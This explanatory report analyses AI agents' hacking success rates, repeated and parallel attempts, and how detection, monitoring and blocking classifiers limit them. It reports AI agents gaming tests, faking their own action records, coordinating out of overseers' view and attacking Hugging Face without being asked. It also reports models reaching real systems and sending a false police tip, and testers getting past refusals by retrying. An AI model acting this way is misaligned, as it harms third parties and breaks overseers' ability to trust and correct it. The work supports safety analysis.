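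AISI had already seen something similar on shorter exercises that test particular hacking skills. It estimates time horizons for these at an 80% success rate, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Even with that limit, Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more on every attempt. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. Setting the threshold below 80% would not have helped, because the suite had no tasks hard enough for the models to fail.

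### What the simulated networks leave out

All these rates were measured on networks where nobody responded to intrusions. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders, and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team or AI system to respond to an intrusion. On a network with active defenders, a failed attempt can alert them and lead them to block the next ones, so an attacker might never get to make ten.

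Agents' ability to avoid notice seems to have improved less than their ability to break in. In September 2026 the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's own exercises. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 100% of attempts to find and exploit software flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On exercises in evading detection, the new model scored 52% and the older one 51%. *AgentCyberRange* likewise found that agents left warning signs when they faced defences.

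Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The same model later succeeded against Zero Energy, a different target, in all 11 completed attempts, but Zero Energy was easier than AISI intended. A setup mistake gave agents access from the start to internal systems they should have had to reach first. The agents still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started with an attacker's foothold already in place.

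Every attempt began with the same unintended access, which may have contributed to all 23 successes, and more runs on the same setup would not have shown how much it mattered. If agents would have got past the missing first stage 10% of the time, the overall success rate would have been about 10% instead of nearly 100%. Ten independent attempts would still have had a 65% chance of at least one success, so the mistake makes less difference than it first appears for an attacker who keeps trying. But if no agent could have got past that stage, every attempt would have failed. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in its next version.

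The 23 successes also came from a single network, Zero Energy. Repeated runs show how consistently an agent can defeat that network, but they reveal little about how many others it could defeat. Zero Energy differs from most companies' systems in ways that could make it easier or harder to attack. It is small and has no cloud services or real users, which gives an intruder less to search but also fewer ways in. It lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and AISI had switched off one built-in Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation.

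Other conditions probably held success rates down. AISI describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and thinks that more tokens, better supporting software or a person guiding the agent could improve results.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the Zero Energy tests also took place with the models' safeguards against hacking switched off. The success rate for an ordinary customer is lower, but these tests did not measure how much lower. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and gives a more permissive version only to approved security users, whom it monitors. Someone who keeps trying to get around the safeguards risks losing access.

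Open-weight models offer much less protection of this kind, because their developers cannot monitor or ban people who run them privately. Refusals can also be inconsistent. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's shorter exercises, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag may grow, because the open models AISI tested had not yet matched the large improvements of April 2026.

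### About thirty real targets

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying operation that had used its model Claude. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company identified and stopped it. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Anthropic attributed the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and found that Claude had carried out 80% to 90% of it independently. The group tried to get into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded at a few.

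If "a few" means three, the success rate was 10% per target, and the result is consistent with true rates from 3% to 24%. If outcomes are independent, an operation with a 10% chance against each of 30 targets has a 96% chance of getting into at least one, even though a 10% success rate would be poor in ordinary work.

The 10% is a share of targets, whereas the success rates from the simulated networks are per attempt. The group may have made many attempts at each target, and it might have succeeded against more of them if Anthropic had not ended the operation. People also chose the targets and did the remaining 10% to 20% of the work. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of what Claude could have done alone, though it reflects real organisations' defences, which the simulations mostly lacked. This campaign was also detected, and undetected ones may have had different success rates.

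At the time, no model could complete The Last Ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, failed all five of their attempts with the full 100 million tokens. Five failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to 45%, but a low rate is more likely, because even the later Opus 4.6 completed only half the steps on average. A tester who looked only at completed attacks could easily have concluded that Claude was not yet useful for serious intrusions. The spying operation needed less from the model, because people could step in where it fell short and the group did not need to breach any particular target.

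More recent attacks also seem to rely on finding weak targets. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency said that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that they exploited no new weaknesses. For these attackers, an agent's success rate against a hardened network like Zero Energy may matter less than how many poorly defended organisations it can attack.

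## Parallel agents that share what they learn: the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

The formulas for repeated attempts mostly assume that attempts are independent, so nothing one agent learns helps the others. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no person had asked them to.

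The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag, and submit it as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, with some safeguards off to measure their full abilities. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

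| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first known request to other agents on OpenAI's systems |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to agents exchanging messages during an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent traffic brings down the shared service that carries the messages, and OpenAI replaces it |
| 7–8 July | ExploitGym resumes, and agents start new message boards |
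| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posts them |
| 11 July | Agents extract data from Hugging Face's servers, then run their own commands on them |
| 12 July | A large share of the runs stop at about 01:30 UTC |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI receives an alert, links its agents to the attack and announces the link |

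### Impossible tasks and a mistaken belief

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible by mistake, because the intended flaw could not lead to the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' main message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Further honest attempts could not solve an impossible task, but OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, and agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

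Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and they could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and believed that an automated scorer would also check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents spent the following days trying to defeat it.

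This belief also explains most of the interest in Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of the 100, 97 expressed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 in task solutions or records of other runs. Wijk and colleagues infer that learning about the scorer was the stronger motive, although they did not check the classifications closely. In its own account, OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions.

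The agents had no success signal. A run ended when the agent submitted its answer, so no agent could see whether the flag alone was enough. If they could have seen their scores, they would have had much less reason to attack another company.

### A few discoveries were enough

OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents it launched. If it was 20,000, the 1,200 that used the message board were 6% of the total and the 700 attackers were 3.5%. Far fewer made the discoveries the attack depended on. One agent found the exposed credentials and, a day later, the first way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private data. Another agent was the first to run commands on those servers. Over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in.

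Sharing makes the greatest difference when an attack needs several discoveries in turn. Suppose it needs n of them, and each agent has a chance p of making any one. An isolated agent has to make them all, so the chance that at least one of k agents completes the attack is

1 − (1 − p^n)^k.

If agents share every discovery, each needs only one discoverer, and the chance becomes

(1 − (1 − p)^k)^n.

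With four discoveries and a 1% chance of each, the results are very different.

| Number of agents | Chance of success if isolated | Chance of success if sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | 16% |
| 300 | 0.0003% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 99.98% |

Sharing has the same effect as letting one agent save its completed steps, except that a different agent can take each step. The gain shown in the table is larger than real agents would get, because the calculation assumes that they recognise every discovery, that each agent gets a try at every stage, and that they do not all fail for the same reason.

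Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it had run for a long time. They ran no experiment to confirm this, and they note that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goals.

A safeguard that works on nearly every run may still fail, because a few runs can be enough to cause harm. After the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can cut agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Suppose that without these safeguards, agents would compromise infrastructure in 1% of runs. A hundredfold cut would reduce that to one run in 10,000, but across 20,000 independent runs, there would still be an 86% chance of at least one compromise.

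### Failures that other agents could learn from

Agents could use the message board to avoid repeating one another's failures. On 9 July an agent volunteered to try to force a restart of its own working environment, although it might never recover. It promised to report back but did not. Over the next ten minutes other agents concluded that the loss was permanent and told everyone not to repeat the test.

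Knowledge could also outlast the agent that gathered it. The agent that started the main board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments.

Many more agents falsified the records of their own actions once one of them shared a usable method. At least three agents seem to have done it before anyone posted an easy way, but their methods did not spread, and one of their runs ended about 22 seconds after it succeeded. Another agent then posted instructions that others could use, and by the end of 9 July at least 30 agents had falsified part of a record. Wijk and colleagues eventually found 96 such agents, about 7% of those they studied, though every case they saw was a small test.

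Mistakes spread in the same way. The agent that handed over its notes also passed on its false belief about the scorer, and much of the group's later work relied on that belief. Other agents announced patterns in when their environments would restart, and some agents rushed their plans because they expected restarts that never came. Agents that share information are no longer independent, so one error can waste the work of hundreds of agents.

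Deleting the messages also did not remove everything the agents had learned. OpenAI erased the earlier boards when it replaced the shared service on 6 July, but agents had new ones two days later. The research model had been trained while agents could use the earlier boards, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced this kind of improvised collaboration. On 19 July, agents built on a different model found material left from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to the service.

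### Costs that fell on single runs

The group could learn some things only if an agent risked its own task, in what Wijk and colleagues call "self-risking experiments". Scoring began only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped, so some agents set up automatic reports that would post to the board after that point. A fault in the setup could have spoiled their own scores. From one report, later agents learned part of how the scorer started, and they used this to plan more precise experiments.

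Coordinators had other agents recruit volunteers, often ones with little budget left. They also approached agents that had already seen the flag illegitimately and thought the scorer would fail them for it. One such agent still had a very large budget, but agreed after others urged it to go ahead: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

This fits Shulman's rule for when an agent turns to aggression, since an agent that expects to fail loses nothing by trying. An agent that expects some chance of passing may also try if it counts the benefit to other agents. Suppose it gives up a 5% chance of passing for an experiment that has a 10% chance of raising the chances of 100 other agents by five percentage points each. On average, the group loses 0.05 passes and gains 0.5.

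Personal risk did deter some agents. The one that first proposed the automatic reports deleted its own report minutes before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. Another tried to delay an experiment it had promised to run, until a fellow agent pressed it to keep its word. It is also unclear how far the volunteers were acting for the group's benefit, because OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some settings and they may have taken messages from other agents as instructions. Either way, losing a volunteer's run did not stop the other agents.

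### How the attack ended and who noticed

The evidence the agents left includes more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed its side of the attack from over 17,000 logged events, according to SecurityBrief UK.

OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May. After the alert of 27 June, on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. When the shared service failed in early July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how important the messages were. OpenAI had a large record, but nobody with the authority to stop the agents understood it.

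Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, with the help of AI that sorts security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents but did not name OpenAI. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and concerned later activity inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI linked this activity to the attack the next day, when it found stolen credentials and Hugging Face recognised some of them. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it designed that monitoring with hindsight.

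No agent told a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered doing so. Having many agents should help defenders here, because one report would have been enough. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1% chance of reporting the attack, the chance of all of them staying silent would have been about one in 170,000. Their silence suggests that the chance per agent was far lower, or that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice.

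Other agents have objected to cheating. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. One agent found a flaw in the grading, and others copied its method from a shared library until whistleblower agents challenged them. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems less than an hour and a half after the start. The agents had a private channel for reporting problems, but nobody was actively watching it.

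The attack on Hugging Face lasted days, and much of it ended for reasons unrelated to detection. Early on 12 July, many runs stopped, including those of all eleven agents that the investigators had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Activity fell sharply, though the remaining agents still copied private source code about a day later. All of them depended on limited computing budgets from OpenAI.

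The agents found no general way to pass the test during the period studied, so they failed by their own standard. But they did break into Hugging Face's systems, where they ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

### The limits of the two investigations

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 agent records, almost all from 7 to 13 July. They could not test the research model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

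The records were too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis. It made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that one researcher jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". OpenAI was also investigating its own failures, and had not finished reviewing how its staff responded to the early signs.

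Neither investigation shows how much the message board changed the agents' behaviour. Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had used it, without a comparison group of similar agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The 700 attackers may therefore have been unusually willing to join.

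### Experiments on whether cheating spreads

An experimenter can separate the influence of other agents from an existing tendency to cheat by controlling what each agent sees. Vaid (2026) did this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade code written just to pass the test. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the faulty test.

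| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No work by teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat marked as accepted, then reversed after an audit | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

These results come from several experiments on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Part of the effect came from learning how the grading worked. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 44% cheated without seeing anyone else do so. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the rate to 96%. The rate rose from 9% to 86% for a second OpenAI model and from 17% to 58% for a third.

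A teammate's cheat could act as permission, as a demonstration of a method that works, or both. The difference between accepted and rejected cheats suggests that permission mattered, but agents also copied rejected cheats, which suggests that the demonstration mattered too. An agent in the Hugging Face attack gave a similar justification: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

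When cheating spreads between agents, the total number of cheats rises, but the first cheat is no more likely. In a team of 16 agents that each have an independent 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 69%, and the average number of cheats is about one. If 94% of the others copy any cheat they see accepted, the average rises to about ten. Estimates of the number of harmful attempts could therefore be ten times too low if they are based on tests of agents working alone.

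Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the networks did not mark any work as accepted. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. That comparison alone does not prove that agents influenced each other, because neighbours could cheat for a shared reason, but the experiments with controlled records support that explanation.

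But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Breaking a rule about test code is also a much smaller step than attacking another company.

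Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. In teams where one agent had cheated but the record did not mark the cheat as accepted, 61 of 80 agents copied it. One warning from an honest agent reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

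## What failed attempts cost and what they reveal

An agent that succeeds in 1% of its attempts fails about 99 times for every success. Each failure uses money and time and may alert someone who can prevent the next attempt. A low success rate protects people only if failures are expensive or lead someone to stop the agent.

### The price of a success

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost per success is c/p. At $10 per attempt and a 1% success rate, that is $1,000. Making attempts ten times cheaper reduces the cost per success as much as making them ten times more likely to succeed, so a model can become more dangerous just by getting cheaper. On AISI's Zero Energy network, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, well under half the cost of GPT-6 Astra's.

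For someone who wants money, attempts are profitable on average if the success rate p is higher than c/V, where c is the cost of an attempt and V is the value of a success. At $168 per attempt, a theft worth $1 million is profitable at any success rate above 0.017%, or one success in about 6,000 attempts. The table also includes invented prices for two other inputs, $3,000 for a week of a specialist's time and $200,000 for a laboratory experiment.

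| What each attempt uses | Cost per attempt | Average spending per success at a 1% success rate | Success rate needed to break even on $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing only | $168 | $16,800 | 0.017% |
| Computing and a specialist's week | $3,168 | $316,800 | 0.32% |
| Computing and an experiment | $200,168 | about $20 million | 20% |

An agent with a 1% success rate would be very profitable in the first case and a waste of money in the third. If agents take over most of the specialist's work, the second case becomes more like the first. For example, if the specialist were needed for only a tenth of the week, an attempt would cost $468 and the break-even rate would fall to 0.047%.

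Because c/p is an average, a group with less than that to spend can still succeed. At low success rates, a group that can spend c/p has about a 63% chance of at least one success, and a group with a tenth of that has about a 10% chance. Ten of these smaller groups together have the same 63% chance as one group with all the money. High costs rule a group out completely only if it cannot afford a single attempt.

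Some inputs are also harder to buy than others. Anyone with $16,800 could rent the computing for a hundred attempts at $168 each. Accounts are harder to replace if the company that provides them checks customers' identities and bans those it catches. Skilled staff and rare materials may be unavailable at any price. A group with enough material for ten experiments can make only ten attempts, so at a 1% success rate its chance of succeeding at least once is just under 10%, however much computing it can afford.

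### The race between success and being stopped

A failure can also end the series. Let d be the stopping chance, meaning the chance that a failed attempt leads to the agent or the whole campaign being stopped. Suppose the agent makes one attempt at a time and can afford as many as it likes. Its first attempt succeeds with probability p. If the attempt fails, the agent gets to try again with probability 1 − d, and its prospects are then the same as at the start. The chance of ever succeeding, S, is therefore

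S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S, which gives S = p / (p + d − pd).

| Success rate per attempt (p) | d = 0.1% | d = 1% | d = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 53% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 9% | 1% |

When an agent's chance of success per attempt and the chance that a failure ends the series are both small, its chance of eventually succeeding depends on the ratio between the two. If both are one in a thousand, the agent has an even chance of eventually succeeding, the same as if both were 1%. Making each attempt ten times less likely to succeed protects people about as much as making each failure ten times more likely to end the series.

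The chance of being stopped can therefore change the bar a developer should set for success per attempt. With a hundred attempts, no risk of being stopped and a tolerable overall chance of success of 5%, the bar was 0.051%, which took about 5,800 straight failures to check. If each failure has a 10% chance of ending the series, the bar rises to 0.52%, even for someone with unlimited money, and checking it takes about 570. But the developer then needs good evidence for the 10%, which could fall if the people defending the target become less watchful.

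Some attackers can also continue after being stopped. If a banned customer can open a new account, the ban only adds to the cost. The average number of bans per success is d(1 − p)/p, or about ten when p is 1% and d is 10%. If each attempt costs $10 and each new account costs $50, bans raise the average cost of a success from $1,000 to about $1,500. An arrest might stop the people arrested for good, but it doesn't stop other groups. If 20 separate groups each have a 9% chance of succeeding before they are caught, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 85%.

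An agent that acts on its own aims may have more to lose from a failure. If one attempt is discovered, the developer can retrain or withdraw every copy of the model, which could prevent attempts in millions of other sessions.

### The defender's dilemma and the intruder's dilemma

The security saying that attackers have to be right only once accounts for p but not d. Bejtlich called this the defender's dilemma and replied with the "intruder's dilemma", in which defenders need to notice only one sign of an intruder. If defenders notice each attempt with probability w, their chance of noticing at least one of k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − w)^k, which has the same form as the intruder's pass@k. Both chances approach 100% as k grows, so the outcome depends on whether the intruder succeeds before being noticed.

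Magonia's *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth*, by a practitioner who develops methods of detecting attacks, argues that the saying is wrong about typical attacks. They have several stages, and each gives defenders another chance to detect them. If an attack has ten stages and defenders have a 20% chance of noticing it at each, they will notice 89% of such attacks before the end. But this assumes that the ten chances are independent. Defenders who can't monitor the computers involved, for example, will miss all ten stages.

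Bejtlich also argued that the chance of discovery grows as an intrusion spreads, whereas the race formula keeps d constant. Suppose the first failure has a 0.1% chance of ending the series, the second 0.2%, the third 0.3%, and so on. An agent with a 1% success rate has about a 31% chance of ever succeeding, compared with 91% if d stays at 0.1%. But d could also fall over time if staff see so many alerts that they stop investigating them.

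An intruder can get in and leave before any of this matters. *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), a post on Bejtlich's TaoSecurity blog, accepts that intruders are harder to detect when they stay briefly and take little data, but counts both as good for the defence. That is reasonable if the damage grows with time, as when a spy reads a ministry's email for a year, but less reassuring if the intruder needs only one small file or the harm is complete within minutes.

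The defender's dilemma is therefore the better description when failures have few consequences. A large organisation's systems record failed logins all day, and its security team learns very little from one more. An attacker who tries a thousand organisations once each may leave only one unremarkable failure at each. Bejtlich's reply is stronger when an intruder has to stay inside one network and move through it, when somebody is watching, and when the response removes the intruder from every machine.

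The company that runs the AI model may be able to see a pattern that no single target can. If each of a thousand failures has a 0.1% chance of being noticed, the company has a 63% chance of noticing at least one. Anthropic had this view in 2025, when it identified the spying operation that had used Claude. Nobody has a similar view of an open-weight model that attackers run on their own computers.

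### When the response comes too late

The race formula assumes that defenders can respond to each failure before the next attempt. Suppose instead that someone launches a hundred attempts at once, each with a 1% chance of success. If defenders don't respond before the attempts finish, the chance of at least one success is 63% whatever the value of d, even if every failure sets off an alarm.

Many cases fall in between. If m more attempts finish between the failure that triggers a response and the response itself, the chance of at least one success is

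1 − (1 − S)(1 − p)^m.

Suppose each attempt lasts an hour and has a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance of leading defenders to stop further attempts, but defenders take two hours to respond. A single agent can finish two more attempts during that delay, which raises its overall chance of success from 9% to 11%. A hundred agents working in parallel can finish 200 more, which raises the chance to about 88%. Defenders would have to respond in little more than a minute to limit the hundred agents to two more attempts.

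Running attempts in parallel doesn't change the computing cost of each one, but it gives defenders much less time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. At that pace, a hundred attempts in a row would take 64 days, while a hundred at once might finish within a day or two. However, the attacker spends more on average. At $168 per attempt and a 1% success rate, launching all hundred at once costs $16,800, while running up to a hundred in sequence and stopping at the first success costs about $10,700 on average. A hundred simultaneous attempts may also be easier to notice.

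For some harms, the response delay determines both whether damage occurs and how much. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner for leaving the tests connected to the internet. In one case, a harmful software package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. At the same rate, it would have run on about 360 in a day.

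### Recorded, noticed, understood and stopped

A failed attempt ends a series only if a system records it, someone notices the record and understands what it means, and someone with the authority to act stops the agent. The chance that a failure ends the series is the product of the chances of each step. If systems record 99% of failures, and staff notice 10% of those, understand half of the ones they notice, and act in time on 80% of the ones they understand, each failure has about a 4% chance of ending the series. An agent that succeeds on 1% of attempts, and keeps trying until it succeeds or is stopped, then has a 20% chance of eventually succeeding. Recording every failure would barely change that chance, but noticing twice as many would reduce it to 11%.

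AI developers usually have good records, because their systems can save a transcript of everything an agent writes and does. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents left tens of thousands of messages on OpenAI's systems, but the attack still lasted for days, and other attacks can go unnoticed for much longer.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) disclosed four kinds of unintended action by Claude models: running commands on outside servers, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, obtaining restricted or paid data, and getting around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the incidents it had disclosed in July and September.

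On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model came across a page about an unsolved killing and used the police tip form to falsely suggest that it had seen someone matching the description, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

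| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 submits the false tip |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police, by their account (Anthropic gives 8 October) |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report |

Anthropic took 72 days to notice that Claude had submitted a false tip, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police already had a record of the tip, but Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they did not know about the incident until Anthropic told them. They then found the message in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. The spam label probably prevented harm, but it also made people less likely to ask where the message came from.

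Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. The case is therefore weak evidence about how soon the company would notice an agent deliberately causing harm, since such an agent might set off other alarms. But with a delay of 72 days, even the slow series on Zero Energy, a hundred attempts one after another, could finish before anyone responded.

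Another incident went unnoticed for longer, even though a record of it had existed for more than six months. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the three incidents it disclosed in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests, but the search left out some tests that had also had internet access. In August, staff came across the missing transcripts while gathering others to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

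The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Incidents this rare are difficult to notice. If the reviewing model had raised a false alarm on one transcript in a thousand, people would have had to check about 9,200 false alarms to find four real incidents.

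Finding all four known incidents is a good sign, but it is limited evidence that the search would catch others. A search that detects only 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also already knew what those four looked like.

Published detection times have a related weakness. Security firms measure an intruder's "dwell time", the number of days between a break-in and its discovery, so their averages leave out intrusions that nobody discovers. Typical delays are therefore probably longer than the published figures, for human intruders and AI agents alike.

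### Blocking an action before it happens

A delayed response would not matter if a system could stop harmful actions before they took effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks what a model is about to do during a test. If the model seems to be trying to escape the test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

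Unlike detection after the event, blocking also prevents attempts that would have succeeded. Suppose a classifier blocks 90% of attempts, whether or not they would have worked. An agent that would otherwise succeed in 1% of attempts then succeeds in 0.1%. If each block ends only one task and the agent can start again, it still has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. If the first block ends the whole series, that chance falls to about 0.1%. Most of the benefit therefore depends on what whoever receives the alert does next.

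If all hundred attempts start together and finish before that person can act, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 9.5%, compared with 63% without a classifier. The 9.5% figure assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent. If all hundred attempts use a kind of harmful action that the classifier has never learned to recognise, it may miss them all.

A classifier also has to target the right behaviour. The one Anthropic described would probably not have caught the false tip, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had permission to use the internet and was not trying to escape. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the cases in its October report in testing. But Anthropic already knew about those cases when it built the tools, so the test is weak evidence that they would block a new kind of mistake. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for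 all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring is reliable. This protects outsiders even from actions that no classifier would recognise.

Some problems become visible only over a series of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not revealed. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Anthropic similarly says that in most of the cases in its October report, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A failed step can therefore lead to a harmful one. OpenAI paused internal access to its model, then restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring based on the whole course of a task.

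### Failures as warnings

A failure that someone notices can be useful even if it does not stop the agent, because it shows what agents are attempting. Let w be the chance that someone notices a failed attempt. The chance that the first success comes without any earlier warning has the same form as the race formula:

p / (p + w − pw).

If people notice 10% of failures, an agent with a 1% success rate will produce about ten noticed failures, on average, before its first success. The chance that it succeeds before anyone notices a failure is 9%, compared with 91% for an agent with a 50% success rate.

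As agents improve, defenders get fewer warnings from failed attempts. An unreliable agent may fail many times before it succeeds, and defenders can learn from those failures what to expect. They don't get that chance if an agent succeeds on its first attempt. If real targets behave like Zero Energy, where one model never succeeded and the next always did, defenders who wait for near misses may never see any.

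Warnings also have to reach people who can use them. The Philadelphia police could not have known from their own records that the tip came from an AI model. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, who welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosure but argued that it showed the need for independent verification. A company that finds a failed attempt in its transcripts can fix its own systems, but other developers and possible targets won't know about it unless the company tells them.

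## Attempts that cannot be repeated

Some attempts cannot be repeated even if nobody catches whoever made them. One reason is that the flaws they relied on get fixed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers by exploiting flaws. *AI models broke out and attacked a third party* (Bloch, 2026) reports that the two companies then worked together to fix them. Once a flaw is fixed, no other agent can use it, including agents that nobody has detected. A fix to widely used software removes the flaw at every organisation that installs it.

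An attempt can also use up something scarce. A group with enough of a rare material for one device cannot build a second if the first fails, even if a thousand copies of the agent that designed it are still running. An attempt can also reveal what someone intends. An accountant who tries to steal from an employer and fails may escape prosecution, but the employer will probably never trust that person with the accounts again. Finally, the opportunity may pass. Someone who releases a fake recording of a candidate on the eve of an election cannot try again once the polls have closed.

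### When to use a single chance

Someone with only one chance has to decide when to take it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this choice for a government that can break into a rival's computers through a flaw the rival doesn't know about. Using the flaw may reveal it, but if the government waits, the rival may find and fix it. The flaw's stealth, S, is the chance that it is still usable after a year in which the government uses it. Its persistence, P, is the same chance for a year without use.

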